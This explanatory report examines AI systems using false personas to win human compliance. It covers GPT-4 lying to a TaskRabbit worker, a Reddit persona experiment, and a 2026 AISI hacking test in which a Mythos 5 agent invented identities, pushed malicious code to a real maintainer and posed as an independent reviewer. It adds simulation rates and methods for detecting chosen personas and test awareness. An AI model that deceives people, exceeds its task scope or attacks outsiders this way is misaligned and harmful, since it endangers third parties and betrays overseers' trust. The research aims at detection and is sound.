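OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center in which the model contacted a worker through the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

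The researchers had set the goal, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, but they had not told it to claim poor eyesight. The model therefore chose the false persona itself, though it was only a short excuse, given when the worker asked. The worker also had a paid job to finish and might have solved the puzzle for a robot too.

Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further in an experiment that became public in April 2025. For about four months, they had language models post comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts posed as ordinary users and claimed life stories that suited the discussion. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Neither the users nor the moderators had agreed to take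 part.

The model adopted these personas under instruction. The researchers decided to hide that a machine was writing, and they told the model it could make up a persona with past experiences. The model supplied the details, but nothing suggests it would have posed as a rape victim without that permission. The researchers' draft paper reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The researchers did not compare the same arguments with and without an invented past, so the life stories may not have made the comments more persuasive.

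### The AISI incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can hack. It gives an agent a simulated computer network and asks it to find a protected piece of data, which can take many hours of unsupervised work. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes what happened in 122 runs of seven models on two such networks.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They found that an agent had been acting against real people on the open internet, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. A review of the records found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

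That agent first tried the permitted routes and failed. It then found a small open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrongly concluded that the project was connected to its task. It submitted a change that contained malicious code. The change would take effect only if the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, approved it. Like the invoice assistant, the agent needed one person's approval to reach its goal.

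The agent looked up the project's human maintainers and created several false identities. It emailed both maintainers under invented names, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) summary of the technical report. One maintainer spoke Danish, and The Decoder reports that the agent switched to Danish to deceive them.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied this from its first account. It then posed as another human user on a second account and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to the summarised reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after its denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".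 The agent then used the first account to publicly thank the second for its independent verification.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

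At least one invented identity may have stayed in use after the run that created it ended. An agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts.

### How much the test itself contributed

AISI says its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents did not break out of anything. These choices explain how an agent could reach a real maintainer and why nothing stopped it, but not why it invented people.

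In some runs of the test, a mistake in the instructions placed the intended solution off limits, so the agent had reason to think that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The mistake does not fully explain the agents' choice, however, because in some runs they behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

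AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or to leave the wider internet alone. It had assumed that models with safety training didn't need these instructions. Professional security testers sometimes deceive people, with a client's permission, to see whether staff will let an intruder in. So an agent that had learned about hacking from human sources and was told to break into a network could have assumed that fake identities were part of the job, even though nobody told it to pose as anyone.

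Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several developers have pursued tasks in ways their operators had not authorised, although the developers have financial incentives worth billions of dollars to prevent this. Both could be right, since a task can encourage deception and a well-trained agent can still refuse to deceive.

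In the same article, OpenAI responded that the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic's spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. Anthropic's fuller response in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counted nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as going out of scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

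AISI said in August that it wanted METR to do an independent review, and by the autumn it was sharing the transcripts for that review. Anthropic has separately agreed to let METR investigate several incidents in other tests, but that agreement does not cover this one.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. If it believed that, its false identities were more like moves in a game than lies to a stranger. AISI described the evidence as mixed in its first report.

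*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the question for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, the system periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, removed misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They either let the agent carry on, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

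With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

It often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 49%, it cited the maintainer's invitation to contribute, which is routine in open-source software. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

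Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. In 18 of 25 runs, a second model judged that the evidence the agent had seen in the meantime suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reading the evidence in a way that favored conclusions that would let it finish the task. They suspect that training had rewarded this, but they had no access to the training details.

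These findings make an innocent misunderstanding less likely but don't rule it out. The researchers had to rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and either may misrepresent why it acted as it did. The replays were also simulations, though Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulated results in only 9% of the replays.

Motivated reasoning would also make a rule against deceiving people less useful. An agent could accept the rule and still sign its messages with a false name if it first persuaded itself that no real person would read them.

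### How often models create false identities in simulations

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether Mythos 5 was unusual. In each challenge, earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be open. AISI tested eight models and measured how far each one went towards attacking an outside party, from researching a target to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party |
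|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The agent usually created a false identity earlier, because it needed an account to send the code from. The figures are therefore best read as a rough minimum for false identities. For example, Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27% of its runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%. Many of its runs ended early because they reached the length limit.

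"False identity" is also a broad category here. An agent that opens an account under an invented name has hidden that it is software, but it may not have made up a life story or told anyone that it is human. These rates don't show how often an assistant would deny being an AI to a customer who sincerely asked.

The wording of the task made a large difference in Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues' *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had provoked it most, but in only 4 of 49 when the instructions included a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The added sentence prevented most, though not all, of the attempts, which supports AISI's point that the missing instruction mattered in July.

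In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated the message as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

Models also gave different reasons for not completing an attack. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, while Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because it can't get an account will probably create more false identities as it becomes more capable, or as accounts become easier to open.

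Some models were much more likely than others to suspect that the simulations weren't real, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have thought it wasn't deceiving anyone. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which may be why they behaved so well. Anthropic thinks better training may also be part of the reason, but AISI says it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

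### Posing as peers

The identities in the July incident fit the definition of a chosen persona, because nobody had told Mythos 5 to adopt them and they served its goal. The second reviewer appeared only after Demir's warning had put the approval at risk, whereas a habit left over from training would not have depended on the warning. The plan to delay the comment is even harder to explain as a habit, because the delay was useful only for making two accounts look like two people.

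Training probably supplied the method. In a well-known case discovered in 2024, human attackers used accounts that were almost certainly fake to press the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used software package, into sharing control of it. Mythos 5 could have read about this and similar schemes. So the view that training produces personas may explain where the agent got the idea, and the view that systems choose personas may explain why it used the idea when it did. The false identity it took from human writing suited the task, as the argument for choosing a persona would predict.

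The people the agent invented posed as the maintainer's peers, ordinary programmers with an interest in the project, and mainly agreed with one another. None of them tried to make him admire them or feel bound to obey, as a charismatic leader in Weber's sense would. They did not spend months befriending him either, since the records of the main run cover only about a day and a half. The agent probably came closest to a relationship by writing in Danish and apologising for an honest mistake.

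Inventing a reviewer suits open-source projects, where a maintainer often can't check every line and so treats a second reviewer's opinion as evidence about the code, just as Daniel's name counts as evidence about an invoice. That opinion only counts as evidence if the reviewer didn't write the code, so the trick depends on the reviewer seeming independent. The invented reviewer also gave the agent a supporter to counter its one doubter. Sasaki and Inaba's experiment with two AI agents suggested that a visible doubter makes people harder to persuade.

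GPT-6 Astra came a little closer to building relationships with people in the simulations. It sometimes submitted harmless improvements before the malicious one, which would give a maintainer a real reason to trust the account. These early contributions built a reputation for competence rather than a friendship. The model also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

The July incident is much better evidence that a system will adopt false identities than that false identities work. Demir's warning was about the code itself, and the invented reviewer's word did not outweigh it. This partly supports the view that information matters more than persona, but it comes from one maintainer who had received an unusually clear warning. AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

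Being exposed probably did the agents little harm, because they could start again under another name. Mythos 5 considered doing this. In one simulated run, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that its account now had a bad reputation and a new one would be clean.

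## How an evaluation could detect persona use aimed at compliance

In the July incident, the agent's reasoning and the timing of its false identities suggested that the identities served its goal. An invoice assistant that becomes a little friendlier when it needs a payment approved would leave no such signs. Each message might be true and pleasant, and nobody could tell from one message whether the friendliness had a purpose. To find out, researchers would have to compare many conversations and measure how people respond.

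### Three things to measure

An evaluation needs a score, H, for how humanlike or relational the assistant's behaviour is. In the simplest version, a conversation scores 1 if the assistant expresses affection, mentions shared history or does anything else on a fixed list, and 0 if it doesn't. H measures only the assistant's manner, so a high score isn't enough to show that the behaviour is aimed at compliance.

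If the assistant uses that manner as a means, H should rise when it needs something from the person. The shift, S, measures this:

S = E[H | needs compliance] − E[H | does not]

E is the average over many conversations. Researchers could run the same invoice, with the same facts and the same owner, under two sets of instructions. Under one, the assistant has to get the payment approved, while under the other it only has to get a decision, so a rejection also completes its task. The assistant asks the owner a question in both cases, which controls for politeness. People soften requests to be polite, and a model that learned from their writing probably does too, so comparing requests with simple notifications would count ordinary politeness as part of the shift.

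The effect, C, measures whether the persona makes people comply:

C = P(comply | persona) − P(comply | plain)

Both requests contain the same facts, and researchers randomly assign each person one of them. C could be large even if no system had ever used the persona on purpose.

Only H, S and C together point to use as a means. Other results have simpler explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
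|---|---|
| The assistant is warm, but no warmer when it needs approval | A trained or instructed manner, which may still influence people |
| It gets warmer when it needs approval, but people approve no more often | A learned habit, or an attempt to use a method that doesn't work |
| It gets warmer when it needs approval, and people approve more often | Possibly use as a means, though a habit could also produce this result |

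The same formulas work for other kinds of persona. A score based only on warmth would miss a system posing as meticulous software, so researchers should score warmth separately from false names and false claims to have checked something.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers run 200 conversations in which the assistant needs an approval and 200 in which any decision will do. Relational cues appear in 62 of the conversations where it needs approval (31%) and in 36 of the others (18%), so S = 0.31 − 0.18 = 0.13. The standard error, which estimates how much this difference would vary by chance from one run of the test to another, is

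√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.04

S is about three standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the calculation assumes the conversations are independent. If researchers reused the same ten invoices throughout, the true standard error could be much larger.

The result also doesn't establish why the shift occurs. Sales letters are friendlier than receipts, and a model could have learned that pattern from human writing without working out that friendliness gets approvals. S doesn't measure whether the friendliness affects the owner.

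The researchers recruit 1,000 people and send half of them a warm request and half a plain one. In the warm group 230 people comply (46%), compared with 190 in the plain group (38%), so C = 0.08, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.14. The persona probably increases compliance, but the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. This result doesn't explain why any assistant was warm.

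If relational cues have the same effect in the assistant's own conversations as in the experiment, its shift in manner increases approvals by roughly 0.13 × 0.08 ≈ 0.01, or about one extra approval per hundred requests. An assistant that became friendlier only with people who respond to friendliness would gain more, and an average across everyone could hide this.

### What existing tests measure

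Researchers already have tools for scoring H. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, introduced AnthroBench, which looks for 14 humanlike behaviours. These include claiming to have a body or a childhood, expressing feelings and building a relationship with the user. One language model plays the user in 960 conversations of five turns each. Three others judge the replies, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two of them find it. (A simple word count picks up first-person pronouns.)

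The four models tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly. Each used first-person pronouns in more than half of its messages and validated the user in more than half. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test that covers only one reply would miss many of them. After showing one humanlike behaviour, a model was more likely to show others in its next reply.

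Ibrahim and colleagues then checked the scores against people's impressions. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many or few of these behaviours. On a standard scale of human likeness, people rated the version instructed to show many of them 4 out of 5 and the version instructed to show few 3.25.

All the behaviours were more common in conversations about friendship and life coaching than in those about careers or trip planning. Researchers measuring S would therefore have to keep the topic the same in both conditions, or they might mistake the effect of a different topic for a change in motive.

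*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 older models with 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative design patterns. Two of its six categories concern personas. "Anthropomorphization" means suggesting that the chatbot is something other than a chatbot, such as a person. "User retention" means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. The table shows how often selected models did each.

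| Model | Anthropomorphization | User retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76% | 65% |
| Average of all 14 models | 35% | 77% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked similar on AnthroBench but quite different on DarkBench, so whether one model seems more humanlike than another can depend on which behaviours are counted. DarkBench's rates are also probably much higher than those in ordinary use, because its prompts encourage the behaviour.

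Both tests measure H, but they can't measure S because they don't give the model anything to gain from the user. They also don't record whether anyone complied.

Tests of manipulation come closer to measuring compliance. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments at Google with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option, and others read one-sided information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

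The researchers counted eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. This difference shows the effect of the instruction to manipulate rather than S, because the model had a goal in both versions. To measure S for these cues, researchers could add a version with no goal and compare its rate with the 8.8%.

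The experiments also recorded what people did, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In the policy conversations, the version with more manipulative cues was not significantly more effective. Appeals to guilt or fear tended to be associated with less change in the intended direction, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings or maligning other groups tended to be associated with more. These are correlations, so the model may have used guilt and fear with people who were already resisting.

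The results don't measure C for a persona. None of the eight cues is warmth or a false identity, and the comparison was with information cards, so it combines the effect of manner with the effects of the arguments and of having a conversation. The cards also varied in persuasiveness. On health, the model with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The donation experiment by Genç and colleagues came closer to measuring C, but it lacked a plain version for comparison.

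Developers' policies help explain why their tests leave S out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse and covers misalignment in a different section. Google DeepMind (2026) says it tracks manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour, resulting in severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, separately from the risk of losing control of the model. A test for misuse measures what a model can do for somebody who wants to manipulate people, so it doesn't need to measure whether the model would start manipulating people by itself.

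AISI's research has a similar gap. Gausen divides influence into deception, persuasion and "relationship-seeking", or producing outputs that encourage people to treat the system as a social partner. Relationship-seeking is close to H, and persuasion is close to C. But all three are capabilities, and a model could be very good at relationship-seeking without doing more of it when it needs someone to comply.

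### Reading a persona from inside the model

Researchers can also look for a persona in the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers computed as it produces each piece of text. A "persona vector" is a direction in this activity that tracks a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary words. They collect responses with and without the trait, average the activity in each group and subtract:

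v = mean(activity | trait) − mean(activity | no trait)

Researchers can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's internal activity points along v as it produces a new reply. With a vector for warmth, this gives a graded version of H, whereas a checklist only records whether a cue is present. Readings taken with and without a need for approval would give S. But outsiders usually can't do this with a commercial model, because its developer keeps the internal activity private.

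In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas in three open models by having them play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, for a total of 1,200 responses. The researchers subtracted the average role from the default Assistant to get the Assistant Axis described earlier, and used it to track a model's persona through a conversation.

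Coding and practical questions kept the models close to the Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on their own workings made them drift from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The model had nothing to gain from this, so a change of persona during a conversation is weak evidence of a goal. If the owner is more upset when a payment is overdue, an evaluation could mistake the assistant's response to her distress for a response to its own need.

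The axis would probably be poor at detecting the two personas in the invoice example. Warmth can be part of the default character, and Llama's Assistant was close to traits such as "supportive" and "diplomatic". Professional roles such as lawyer and researcher also lie near the Assistant end of the axis, so a model posing as an accounts clerk might hardly move along it. A vector built for claiming to be human would be better for detecting "Daniel".

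### Telling a chosen persona from a trained one

When a model becomes warmer because it needs approval, it may have learned to do so in training. Researchers can distinguish this habit from a choice by changing the model's situation in ways that matter only if it is using the persona to get approval.

| What researchers change | If the persona is trained | If the persona is chosen |
|---|---|---|
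| The goal: a rejection now completes the task too | The warmth mostly stays | The warmth falls |
| The listener: the message goes to an employee who can't approve payments | The warmth mostly stays | The warmth falls |
| The belief: the model learns that plain messages get more approvals | The warmth mostly stays | The warmth falls |

The first two changes can mislead, because a persona-switching router of the kind Marks and colleagues described might also respond to them if training had rewarded approvals. Changing the belief is more informative, because an old habit should persist after the model learns that it no longer works.

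Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way of changing models' beliefs that researchers could adapt. They wanted to know whether models do what their users and developers want, or whatever they believe will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so both kinds of model behave alike.

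To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete their coding task only by breaking the promise.

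They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward.

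Højmark and colleagues had first tried teaching the models about one party at a time, which didn't work. One of their test models, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which EU law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. To avoid such inferences, they made the two parties want opposite things and used the difference between the copies as their measure:

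gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

Here f is a behaviour, such as breaking the promise, and R is how often the model does it. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

An evaluation of personas would face the same problem. If a model learned only that warm messages get more approvals, it might become warmer because it inferred that people enjoy warmth. The documents should therefore separate what gets approved from what people enjoy. One copy of the model could learn that people approve warm requests more often, although they find them tiresome. The other could learn that people enjoy warm requests but approve plain ones more often. Researchers would then test both copies with and without a need for approval.

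| What the copy has learned | Warm when it needs approval | Warm when any decision will do |
|---|---|---|
| Warm requests work, but people prefer plain ones | 52% | 34% |
| Plain requests work, but people prefer warm ones | 20% | 30% |
| Gap | 32 points | 4 points |

If a model uses warmth where it expects warmth to work, and mainly when it needs an approval, that would be good evidence that it chose the persona. If its warmth were a fixed habit, both gaps would be close to zero. If it were trying to please people, the gaps would be negative, because it would write the kind of message it thought they liked.

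Højmark and colleagues left examples of AI models adopting the behaviour out of their documents, since a model might simply have imitated them. For the same reason, the invoice documents should describe how people respond to messages without mentioning any assistant that writes warm ones.

Changes in the rate of false identities need a different scale, because false identities will probably be rare. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 53% are both three percentage points, but the first is a fourfold increase. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate of the behaviour. On this scale, the rise from 1% to 4% is about 1.4 and the rise from 50% to 53% is only about 0.12.

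Before relying on the method, researchers should try it on models whose motives they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please. But the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think training had not fully instilled the intended motive. To check the method on personas, researchers could train one model to be warm with everyone and another to be warm only when it helps secure compliance, then see whether the method can tell them apart.

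A gap of zero would be hard to interpret with an unfamiliar model, because it could mean either that the model's warmth is a habit or that the documents didn't work. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the results became reliable, and their models did not always recall the new facts during complicated tasks. The method also assumes that the extra training changes only the intended beliefs. It requires training many copies of a model, and Højmark and colleagues made 36 for each version of o3 to study three minor features of coding style.

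### Models that recognise the test

A model that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the testers want. One set of tests put Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model in extreme situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. In all three kinds of scenario, the model often said it thought it was being tested. Anthropic said it withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

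Anthropic later reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. If a model avoids relational cues whenever it suspects a test, S will come out too low, and the evaluation may find no shift only because the model recognised the test.

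Changing a model's beliefs through training, instead of stating them in the instructions, avoids part of this problem. When Højmark and colleagues described the conflicting preferences in the instructions, some models treated the conflict as a test. One decided to do what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice. A model that learns the preferences from training documents doesn't see them stated in its instructions, although more capable models may learn to notice planted beliefs.

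A request to chase a $4,200 payment is also less suspicious than a blackmail scenario because it looks like ordinary office work, and researchers could take the wording from real requests. Companies could also look for the shift in actual use by scoring the assistant's messages with and without an approval pending. Language models could do the scoring, as they did for Sharma and colleagues. But nobody would have assigned the approvals at random, so a difference in scores could have another cause. For example, the assistant might be friendlier in December because the people around it are.

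Researchers can't rely on a model to explain its motives, either. In tests designed to reveal grader-pleasing, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal activity suggesting awareness of a grader that neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned. If an assistant wrote "she approves more when I'm friendly", that would be useful evidence of a plan, but the absence of such a statement would prove little. S and the belief test avoid this problem because they depend only on what the assistant does.

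### Real people, over weeks

Simulated users make it affordable to run thousands of conversations, but they may change how a model behaves. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini produced manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Making simulated users more humanlike doesn't solve this, because a user can seem human and still behave unusually. The simulated user in AnthroBench scored 4.46 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it was talking to. Simulations are suitable for a first estimate of S, which researchers should then check with real users. They can't establish C, which depends on whether real people comply.

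C may also change over time. In AISI's four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that liking for a warm model and sadness at losing it moved in opposite directions, so a result from the first week might not hold in the fourth. Researchers could randomly assign firms to a warm or a plain assistant for several months and compare approvals each week. They would need many firms, since approvals within one firm depend on the same few people. They should also compare how often people check what the assistant tells them, because its manner might affect how carefully they check more than what they approve.

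Testing whether a persona can make people approve payments they should refuse raises ethical problems, because researchers would have to ask people to approve such payments. Akbulut and colleagues reduced the risk by inventing everything that could have harmed participants' finances or health, including the funds, the supplements and the organisations asking for donations. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz showing that they understood what had been false.

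Researchers could do the same with invoices by paying volunteers to run the accounts of an imaginary firm, then telling them which messages were part of the experiment. People would probably be less careful with an imaginary firm's money than with their own. Adding a bonus for every correct decision would help, but it couldn't reproduce the stakes of a real $4,200 payment. Experiments that are safe to run may therefore be a poor guide to the most damaging cases.

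### When warmth serves the user

Even if S and C are both clearly positive, the assistant may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose a physiotherapy app becomes more encouraging when a patient is about to skip her exercises, and as a result she does them. The app uses a warm persona to get her to comply, but she installed it because she wanted to be pushed. An evaluation can show that a system uses its persona this way, but someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

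For the invoice assistant, researchers could make this judgement easier by including some invoices with mistakes and calculating C separately for them. If warmth mainly leads owners to approve correct invoices sooner, it may be helping them with a chore. If owners also approve more invoices with the wrong account number, the warmth is probably making them less careful. Researchers could also tell owners that the assistant becomes friendlier when it needs approval, and ask whether they want it to stop.

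User ratings would be a poor substitute for these checks. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A developer could therefore train a warm assistant that scores well on helpfulness but makes its users worse at checking invoices.

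Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt to manipulate someone is harmful even when it fails, because it tries to bypass the person's reasoning. Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets a higher bar. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, but only if, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A friendly reminder about a genuine bill would almost certainly be legal, while a system that posed as an invented employee and persuaded clerks to pay a fraudster would be much more likely to break the law. The ban on manipulative techniques covers any with the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator could use a large C as evidence even if nobody could show that the system had chosen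 its persona.
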